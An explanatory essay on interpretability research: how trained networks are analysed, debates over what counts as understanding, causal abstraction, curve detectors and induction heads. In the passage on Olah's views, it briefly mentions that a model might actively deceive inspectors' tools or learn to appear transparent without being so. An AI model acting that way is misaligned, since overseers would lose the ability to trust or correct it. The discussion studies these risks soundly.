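# What trained neural networks have learned, how well we understand it, and whether that knowledge can guide safer design

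## What is the question, and where did it come from?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of additions and multiplications. These networks translate text, label photographs and run chatbots. Engineers write the code that does the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers it uses, by repeatedly correcting them on a large body of examples. Anyone can measure how well the resulting system performs, but nobody wrote down what it contains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on this problem, that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

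Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned. Much of the work is motivated by safety, since a developer who could read a network's contents might catch a dangerous flaw before releasing it. Some researchers have also hoped that this knowledge might let people design new networks deliberately, whereas today they mostly try things and keep what scores well.

### Architecture, weights and activations

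Before training a neural network, people choose its architecture and its training procedure. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, what operation each layer performs, and which layers feed into which. The training procedure includes the data, a measure of error (the loss), and a rule for correcting the network when the error is high.

The architecture leaves many values to be set by training. A layer consists of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, and each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. The weights usually start out random. In training, the network processes some examples, and the training procedure computes the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For the largest systems, this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples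 and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most leading general-purpose models share one type of architecture, the transformer, so much of the difference between them is in their weights.

After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations, the values that the neurons produce, change with each input. In an image network, some neurons in the first layers might produce high values wherever the picture contains an edge, and some in deeper layers might do so for faces. Edge detectors form during training, without anyone programming them, because they help reduce the error.

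### Ten weights in full view

Since every weight sits in a computer file, it may seem odd to call a network's contents unknown. A very small case shows why the file does not settle the matter. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a collection of tiny trained networks, which ARC's *AlgZoo* describes. One of them has just ten weights. It takes in two numbers, one after the other, and gives a score to each position, and the higher score is supposed to mark the position of the second-largest number. With only two numbers, that means the smaller one. The trained network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. By studying it, ARC's researchers worked out a tidier version, with weights they set by hand, that never gets it wrong. Here are all ten of its weights:

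| Connection | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| from the incoming number | +1 | −1 |
| from A's previous value | −1 | +1 |
| from B's previous value | +1 | −1 |
| to the score for the first position | +1 | −1 |
| to the score for the second position | −1 | +1 |

Each neuron adds up the values it receives and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the first number, A holds 3 and B holds 0. At the second number, A receives 5 from the input and −3 from its own previous value, so it holds 2. B receives −5 and +3, which total −2, so it holds 0. The first position then scores 2 and the second scores −2. The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

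A person could repeat these steps for any pair of inputs and always get the right output without noticing what the network does. Working that out takes some algebra. For inputs x and y, neuron A equals y − x if that is positive and zero otherwise, and neuron B equals x − y if that is positive and zero otherwise. The two scores are therefore y − x and x − y. The network subtracts each number from the other and compares the results. The table doesn't include this description of what the network computes, so someone had to derive it.

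The derivation gets harder quickly. ARC trained a network with 32 weights to find the second-largest of three numbers, and its researchers believe they more or less understand it. Their network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers has 432 weights and answers correctly 95.3% of the time. Despite substantial effort, they cannot fully explain it, even though all its weights are available to download. They at least know which task the network performs, because they chose it. A large language model has billions of weights, and its developers trained it to predict text without specifying which skills it would learn.

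Testing a network from the outside also does not show how it arrives at its answers, even when its score is perfect. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that track whether the count of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, but by the paper's threshold, ten needed only two internal units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The paper also found differences among language models that were completing a sentence with the right person's name. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, relied on three of its attention heads (components that move information between words), whereas five other models with the same architecture needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

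### Features and circuits

Researchers who want to describe what a network has learned need units larger than a single weight. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) provided much of the vocabulary for these units, using the image-recognition network InceptionV1 as its main example.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, where a direction is a particular mixture of the neurons in one layer. In the simplest case the mixture contains a single neuron, such as one that becomes active only for wheels. Other features are represented only by several neurons active together in fixed proportions.

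A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 detects cars by combining features for wheels and windows. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal features and computations.

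Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, complicate the obvious first step in studying a network, which is to record what each neuron responds to. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause is superposition, in which a network spreads features across many neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons.

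Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a dictionary that a second network learned from the activations of the first, and a component of a circuit. The paper attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

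### Four uses for looking inside

The question of whether such knowledge could guide design has a fairly definite source, a post of 1 November 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) explains how Olah thought interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Olah led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI, and had earlier worked at Google Brain.

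These are Olah's views as Hubinger understood them, and Hubinger warned at the start of his post that Olah might not hold all of them. Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. He also asked readers to credit many of the ideas to a wider circle of researchers around *Distill*, a journal he had founded for work that explains machine learning systems.

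Hubinger listed four uses for interpretability, and Olah ranked auditing highest. In an audit, developers would inspect what a system had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. Hubinger added that this requires the system not to be actively deceiving the inspectors' tools. The Clarity team measured its progress with a game in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

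Developers could also use interpretability during training, to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work, and Hubinger warned that a model might learn to look transparent without being so.

Another use was what Olah's circle called a microscope, in which developers would train a network to predict data, never let it act in the world, and study its insides to find out what it had learned about the data. A microscope version of Google Translate would give users access to the knowledge of languages that the network had acquired in order to translate, rather than translations. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, AI systems that take actions themselves, and mostly placed his hopes elsewhere.

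That leaves deliberate design, which Olah ranked just behind auditing. Hubinger described the field in 2019 as one where researchers tried many techniques on standard tests and kept whatever worked. With much better tools for looking inside models, they might instead learn why a model works and use that knowledge to improve it. The same knowledge should also help them predict when the model will fail.

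Olah also expected a less obvious benefit: if partial understanding of models became normal, the part that remained unknown would start to bother people. In machine learning, not knowing how one's model works is completely normal. Olah compared this to a world where the only bridges anyone has ever seen are unprincipled piles of wood. People there might not realise what there is to worry about in building a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, a bridge without such an analysis looks alarming.

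Olah's proposal was as much about changing how researchers work as about any technique. He wanted a large share of the field to catalogue what existing models contain, circuit by circuit, without trying to build new ones. He saw that career incentives discouraged this, because researchers usually got jobs and tenure by publishing conference papers with record scores. *Distill* was his attempt to give this cataloguing work academic standing. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complex systems that nobody had designed.

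All of this presupposes that people can understand large networks, and Hubinger reported that Olah was unusually confident that they can. Olah imagined translating a network back into code that a person could read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel, the very large program at the core of the Linux operating system. He did not expect the task to get steadily harder as models improved. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are harder to understand, and Olah guessed that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. He thought more powerful models were clearer again, and found InceptionV1 more readable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. He expected this trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

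A comparison of image networks is limited evidence for that claim, as Daniel Filan argued in a review under the post a year or so later. Even if a network uses concepts that people would find easy, Filan argued, people may not be able to recover them from the weights. Humans have many simple concepts, and neuroscientists struggle to identify them from the wiring of a brain.

### The wager

If understanding networks helps people deliberately design better ones, then interpretability research also speeds up progress in AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, which many people who worry about safety would rather slow down. Hubinger raised this objection himself and conceded that the research probably does have this effect. Olah accepted that this was a drawback, and his answer was a bet that depended on a rival method of design.

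The rival approach was neural architecture search, an automated procedure that proposes, tests and selects architectures. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides it into three parts. The search space defines which architectures the procedure may consider. The search strategy picks candidates from that space, for instance by making small random changes to the best ones so far. Performance estimation gives each candidate a score, most simply by training it and testing it on fresh data, and the strategy uses these scores to guide the search. This basic loop needs only the scores, so nobody has to know what a candidate network has learned.

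Architecture search was a serious competitor when Hubinger wrote. It had become mainstream after Zoph and Le published a search in 2017 that used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks and matched good existing results on standard image and language tests. Later methods needed less computation, and Elsken and colleagues reported that automated search had already beaten hand-made architectures on some tasks, including image classification.

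In Hubinger's account of Olah's argument, how interpretability affects capabilities and safety depends on whether design based on understanding can beat automated approaches of this sort. If it can, capabilities will advance faster, but the whole field will have a reason to move to deliberate design. Olah expected that shift to help considerably with making AI systems safe, and was willing to bet that this benefit would outweigh the harm from faster capabilities. If it can't, interpretability loses that benefit but doesn't speed up capabilities, and it can still be used for auditing and other purposes.

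Raemon, a commenter on the post, thought the argument was clever and was wary of it for that reason. He said its two branches seem to leave out a possible world where opaque methods never reach general intelligence, but moderately well-understood designs reach it without being reliable enough to be safe. In that world, some understanding is worse than none. Hubinger replied that he doubted opaque methods would necessarily fall short, since evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. He added that transparency research opens up safer routes to AGI, and that if one of them turns out to be the shortest, even developers who don't care about safety will take it.

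Rohin Shah, another commenter, denied that any cleverness was involved. He wrote that in nearly every branch of engineering, people build things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately. On that view, better understanding makes safe and useful systems more likely, and Raemon's scenario is the one that needs extra assumptions.

Olah himself thought principled design needed a great deal of progress before it could challenge architecture search and the prevailing style of machine learning, which he called "formidable competitors". He found this somewhat reassuring. He thought interpretability had already begun to help with safety, and would do so well before it accelerated capabilities. He would have been more cautious about the argument if he had thought the work was speeding up capabilities at the time.

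### Two kinds of knowledge

Steven Byrnes objected in the same comments that the discussion had mixed up two kinds of understanding. The first is knowledge of a trained model, meaning what the weights and activations of one particular network represent and compute. The second is knowledge of design choices, meaning why a given architecture, training method or setting works well for a given job. For the ten-weight network, the first kind includes knowing that it compares two numbers by subtraction, and the second includes knowing why two neurons are a good number for this task or why this way of training finds a solution at all.

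Byrnes thought that knowledge of a trained model was great for safety, whereas knowledge of design choices helped capabilities a lot but safety not much. Architecture search competes only with knowledge of design choices, so on his account the wager was partly about the wrong thing. He also predicted that researchers would come to understand design choices through their ordinary work, and that those who did would outcompete those who relied on automated search. He saw no similar pressure to study trained models, so that work might not happen unless people like Olah made it a priority.

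Olah welcomed the distinction and explained that people blur it because many of them expect knowledge of trained models to produce knowledge of design choices. He reasoned that someone who can see what a network has learned learns far more from each experiment than whether a score went up or down, and may notice where the network could use more neurons. He acknowledged that it was unclear how much this would help in practice.

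Olah had another reason to connect the two. The year before, he had asked several machine learning researchers he respected, at leading groups, what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to give them concrete steps for improving their models. Olah concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do that, "but that's also the point at which it helps capabilities".

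## What would count as understanding what a network has learned?

Olah's plans depend on people being able to understand a trained network, and researchers disagree about what that would take. A few months before Hubinger's post, Lillicrap and Kording argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that people understand the code that trains a network far better than the network it produces, and that this may never change.

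### Short code and long weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to follow every line. Training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that, at least so far, people need a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully.

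Lillicrap and Kording compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to put good Go play into instruction books, but any short list of rules still leaves out much that would improve play. A network that plays Go well therefore has to be complicated. They thought the same was true of knowledge about everyday objects. An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No shorter statement implies all of these facts, so a network that has learned them has to store them separately.

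They conceded that they might be wrong. Many things that seemed impossible have turned out to be possible, and future AI systems might understand networks that people can't. They also said that success would mean having a language for describing trained networks that was good enough for people to write a powerful one directly, without training it. ARC's researchers did this for their ten-weight network when they set the weights of the improved version by hand.

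The argument is strong against expecting a short description of everything a large network knows, but weaker against expecting a long one that people consult one part at a time. Olah had the long kind in mind when he compared the result to the Linux kernel. No engineer remembers the whole kernel, but engineers can still find and fix a fault in it. Similarly, Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, saw no guarantee that every trained network has a satisfying description, but thought it reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all its weights and activations.

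Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, disputed the other half of the argument. They agreed that people understand the code, but denied that this amounts to understanding the network. By their standard, a person who understands neural networks could hear that the best model for a task has 100 layers and reply that 101 would be better. Nobody can do this reliably. Programmers can trace the effects of a mistake in ordinary code and explain why it is a mistake, but they often can't do the same for a bad choice of architecture. Ierusalem and Senin also denied that length explains the difference. They wrote that if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better.

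In Byrnes's terms, Ierusalem and Senin were asking for knowledge of design choices. Their standard suits the hope that understanding will lead to better architectures, but it doesn't suit auditing well, because someone with a reliable formula for choosing the number of layers might not know whether a particular model contains something dangerous.

### A chip that people already understood

Researchers can test whether a method produces understanding by trying it on something people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated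 chip, treated the games as three behaviours of an animal, and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores on the chip). Then it fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. None of the methods led to this account.

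| Method | What it turned up | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped all three games, 1,565 had no effect, and some stopped a single game | No transistor is specific to a game; they implement simple functions such as addition |
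| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong apparent preference | Those transistors have no direct connection with brightness |
| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms that resemble brain signals | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the decoder on the status bits | In *Pitfall*, the influence of the accumulator on the registers |
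| Summarise all the activity as six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes an instruction |

Interpretability researchers use methods closely related to several of these. They remove parts of a network to see what breaks, which they call ablation, and they look for inputs that make a neuron active. The removal experiment is a reason for caution about both. *Donkey Kong* fails without a particular transistor, but it would be careless to call that a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because its job is not specific to the game.

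The study has limits as evidence about neural networks. Jonas and Kording described their use of the methods as naive, and the simulation was so slow that they only watched the games start up. They thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers can often do something similar with a neural network, since they can give it any input.

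Lindsay proposed testing neuroscience methods on artificial networks rather than on a microprocessor, partly because networks resemble brains more closely and partly because nobody knows in advance how they work. A researcher who already knows how a chip works may credit a method with an insight that came from a textbook. By her standard, a method succeeds if it suggests a hypothesis about how the network works and new experiments then confirm it. She pointed out that some popular assumptions had already failed this kind of test. In artificial networks, neurons that respond very selectively are often unimportant for the task, and strong selectivity can even go with worse performance.

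### Four claims about one small network

To apply a standard like Lindsay's, researchers need to specify which hypothesis they are testing. "The network represents the sum of two numbers" could mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Suppose a network takes in three whole numbers, x, y and z, and should output their total. It has four neurons:

| Neuron | Value | Effect on the output |
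|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | added |
| B | z | added |
| C | x | none (its outgoing weight is zero) |
| D | the amount by which x exceeds 9, otherwise zero | subtracted |

A researcher who has not worked this out tests the network on numbers from 0 to 9 and finds that it is always right. She suspects it adds x and y first, then adds z.

**The information is there to decode.** She can check this with a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. She runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, and labels each recording with the correct value of x + y. She then trains the probe on some recordings and tests it on the rest. The probe succeeds because neuron A holds x + y. But a probe for y would also succeed, by subtracting neuron C's value from neuron A's, even though no neuron holds y and the network never computes y.

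A powerful probe may also do well by memorising chance patterns in the data. Barez and colleagues describe a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success may reflect the probe's own capacity. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, and treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses rather than an explanation.

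**The network uses the information.** To test this, the researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. In amnesic probing, she trains a probe that reads the information along one direction in the space of activations. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, she then replaces h with h − (h·w / w·w)w, which removes whatever part of h lies along w. If the probe reads x from neuron C, C becomes zero and the totals stay correct, but if it reads x + y from neuron A, the network outputs z alone.

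Barez and colleagues warn that both outcomes can mislead. If the output doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to get the answer. If the output does change, the researcher may have damaged something else along with the property she wanted to remove. A part can also be necessary for a behaviour without doing the job the researcher has in mind, as in the microprocessor example.

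**Changing the information changes the output as predicted.** Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say (5, 0, 4), and records that A is 5. She then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. She runs the base input again, but sets A to 5 before the network computes its output. If A holds x + y, the network should now output 5 + 3 = 8, and it does. This result is better evidence than a wrong answer after removing the information, because few of the many kinds of damage that cause wrong answers would produce exactly 8.

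**The explanation covers all the behaviour.** The network has passed every test so far, but it outputs 11 instead of 14 when the input is (12, 1, 1). The researcher's experiments only used values of x up to 9, where neuron D is zero, so none of the results depended on that neuron.

Barez and colleagues define scores for how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. The necessity score is the fraction of the network's performance that disappears when researchers overwrite the proposed parts with reference values. The sufficiency score is the fraction that remains when they overwrite everything else. For inputs up to 9, neurons A and B have a perfect sufficiency score, because the network stays correct with C and D fixed at zero. The score depends on the inputs researchers choose, and someone worried about rare and dangerous behaviour may not know which inputs to include. This is harder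 in large models, which often have several ways to produce the same behaviour and may handle unusual cases with parts outside the main circuit.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses the patching test to define when an algorithm describes a network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each of its steps to some part of the network's activations, so that changing a step and changing the matching activations always lead to the same output. Researchers usually change a step with an interchange intervention, which gives the step the value it would have had on a different input. They report the share of these interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

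Two simple algorithms could explain the adding network. Algorithm P computes x + y and then adds z. Algorithm Q computes y + z and then adds x. They always give the same total, so no amount of ordinary testing can tell them apart, but interventions can. With the same base (1, 2, 3) and source (5, 0, 4), they predict:

| Algorithm | Step taken from the source | Remaining number from the base | Predicted output |
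|---|---|---|---|
| P | x + y = 5 | z = 3 | 8 |
| Q | y + z = 4 | x = 1 | 5 |

The network outputs 8 when the researcher patches A, as P predicts. For Q to fit, patching some set of neurons would have to give 5, but patching B gives 7, patching A and B together gives 9, and patching C or D changes nothing. If each step has to correspond to a set of whole neurons, P fits the network and Q doesn't.

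That requirement is hard to defend because networks often spread a feature across several neurons. Researchers therefore usually allow each step to correspond to a mixture of neurons, and they train a mapping to find the mixture that makes the outputs agree. Suppose our researcher looks at U = A + B − C, which equals y + z for any input. U, B, C and D fully describe the network's state, because she can always recover A as U − B + C. Now she takes U = 4 from the source run and keeps B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0 from the base run. A becomes 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the network outputs 2 + 3 = 5, as Q predicts.

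Q therefore also passes the test for inputs up to 9, but the mapping does arithmetic that the network never does. It reads x from neuron C, which has no effect on the network's output. It then calculates the value of A that would make the total correct and puts that value into the network.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

This example is contrived, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in networks trained in the ordinary way. One of these networks computes "exclusive or", which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Logic gates can do this in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds.

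The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

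Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible in this sense. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation, and the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

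The result depends on the set-up. All the explanations consist of logic gates, and apart from some added noise the network has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways for an explanation to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that has more to do. They acknowledged that their networks are very different from large language models, but argued that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

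One could reply that we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to an earlier dispute about patching. Critics had argued that patching can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how a network works. Defenders answered, among other things, that their explanations still let people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

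How much this reply helps an auditor depends on the tests behind it. Two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one, and auditors look inside the network to learn how it will behave on untested inputs. For people who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubted that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

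### Almost any algorithm, almost any network

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations under fixed rules about which parts of a network could correspond to which parts of an explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped those rules and allowed any mapping that rewrites a layer's activations without losing information, however complicated the mapping is. They proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values from other inputs.

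The proof makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks, though they note settings where the ones about information and outputs fail. The proof uses an idea similar to the trick with U. Because the activations identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, then set the activations so that the network gives the same output. The network therefore matches the algorithm perfectly, but we learn nothing from this match about how the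 network normally works.

A mapping that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings for Pythia, a family of small open language models. They gave the models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has a single intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With a complex enough mapping, the algorithm matched the models on 100% of interventions, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. An untrained model can't complete the sentence, so the ability must have come from the mapping.

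The mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were not in the mappings' training data. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and suggest checking whether a mapping works on genuinely new inputs. This check would catch some false explanations, but it comes with no general rule for how different the new inputs need to be.

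Researchers can also restrict the mapping. Most work on causal abstraction allows only linear mappings, on the assumption that networks represent features as directions, as Olah and colleagues proposed. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's success at the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read this as evidence for linear features but admitted that they couldn't justify the inference formally. The linear mappings also sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that the mappings had learned part of the task themselves.

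The restriction also has a drawback, because networks may store some information in non-linear ways, and researchers who allow only linear mappings may then overlook real mechanisms. But if they allow any mapping, they will find mechanisms that aren't there, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. The older debate about how powerful a probe should be faced the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues say that nobody ever resolved it. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear mappings where there is independent reason to think that the features are linear.

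Causal abstraction is still useful. A high score is much better evidence when the mapping is simple, the match also holds for new inputs, and an untrained network fails the same test. But the score always reflects an assumption about how the network stores information, and the test alone cannot confirm that assumption.

### From one network to another

Even a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another. The parity networks in the previous section all had perfect scores but relied on different numbers of internal units. Trott points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) that researchers lack clear principles for deciding when a finding carries over, or even what it means for two networks to have the same circuit. He suggests that two circuits might correspond in what they do, when they form during training, where they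 are in the network, how they interact with other parts, or which region of the space of possible weights they occupy.

He tried out two of these, timing and position, on a simple component: attention heads that focus on the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. He tracked them through training in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine versions of each size starting from different random weights. The timing was regular. In nearly all the models, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head focused on the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention, which does not prove what the models use them for.

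The heads also appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models. Trott thinks progress will come from findings like this, as researchers learn which features of a model's design lead to which internal mechanisms. That would connect the two kinds of knowledge Byrnes separated, but it requires finding the same mechanism in many networks, and so far researchers have mostly been able to do this for very simple ones.

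## What had researchers found out by the early 2020s?

Some of the first evidence that different networks learn the same mechanism came from image models. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

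Olah and colleagues borrowed their three-claim format from Theodor Schwann, a biologist who used it to summarize early cell theory in 1839. Schwann was right that living things are built from cells, but badly wrong about how cells form. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's claim about cell formation did.

### Curves

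Many researchers doubted that neurons detect anything as definite as a curve or a dog's head. A neuron that seems to detect eyes might really respond to a texture that tends to appear near eyes. Olah's team chose the curve detectors in InceptionV1 as a test case because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agreed that networks detect, and because a computer can draw as many curves as an experiment needs.

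*Curve Detectors* describes the tests, many of them on a single neuron. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to find images that made the neuron as active as possible, and always got curves, even when they set it to produce varied images. When they rotated a photograph that activated the neuron, its activity faded and a neighbouring curve detector became active instead. Together, the detectors covered every orientation. Simple computer-drawn curves could raise the neuron's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average.

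The neuron's weaker responses were harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how active the neuron had been. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves, but it was active in 11% of all cases, mostly weakly, and he had noticed no curve in many of those images. When the researchers weighted each case by the strength of the response, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest partly to labelling mistakes, because when they traced what had activated the neuron, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That may be right, but it means correcting the labels that were supposed to be an independent check. Barely perceptible changes to a drawing could also shift the neuron's activity by several standard deviations.

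The weights provided a different kind of evidence. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the detector is most active when the earlier detectors find short pieces of curve that line up into a longer one. Pieces with the opposite orientation make it less active. In detectors with other orientations, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

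The researchers tested this account by building a version of the curve detectors with weights they set by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the two versions on drawn curves and finds that the hand-set neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations. Lillicrap and Kording had said that real understanding would let people write a powerful network directly, and the team came close to that for this small part of InceptionV1.

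Olah and colleagues also traced circuits in later layers. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to both. One layer has a neuron devoted to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs, Olah and colleagues concluded that it wasn't simply failing to tell the two apart. This was their main reason for proposing superposition.

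Universality had the least support. The team had seen curve detectors in four families of image network, but called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically. They thought that research on circuits could continue if universality were false, but that researchers might then have to study a few important models one by one.

### Induction heads

Olah later moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he and his colleagues studied transformers trained to predict the next token. In very small ones, they found a mechanism they named the induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

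Suppose a story has introduced Marta Quill and has now reached "Marta" a second time. For simplicity, treat each name as one token. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Quill" now also holds the information that "Marta" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Marta", with this stored information at earlier positions. The best match is the position of "Quill", so the head copies "Quill" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

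A single attention head can't do this, because it compares the current token only with what is stored at each earlier position. Without the first step, nothing stored at the position of "Quill" shows what came before it. The first step requires previous-token heads like those Trott tracked through training.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a table of memorised pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that mechanisms of this kind account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it in 34 transformers over the course of training by comparing each model's error on the 50th token with its error on the 500th.

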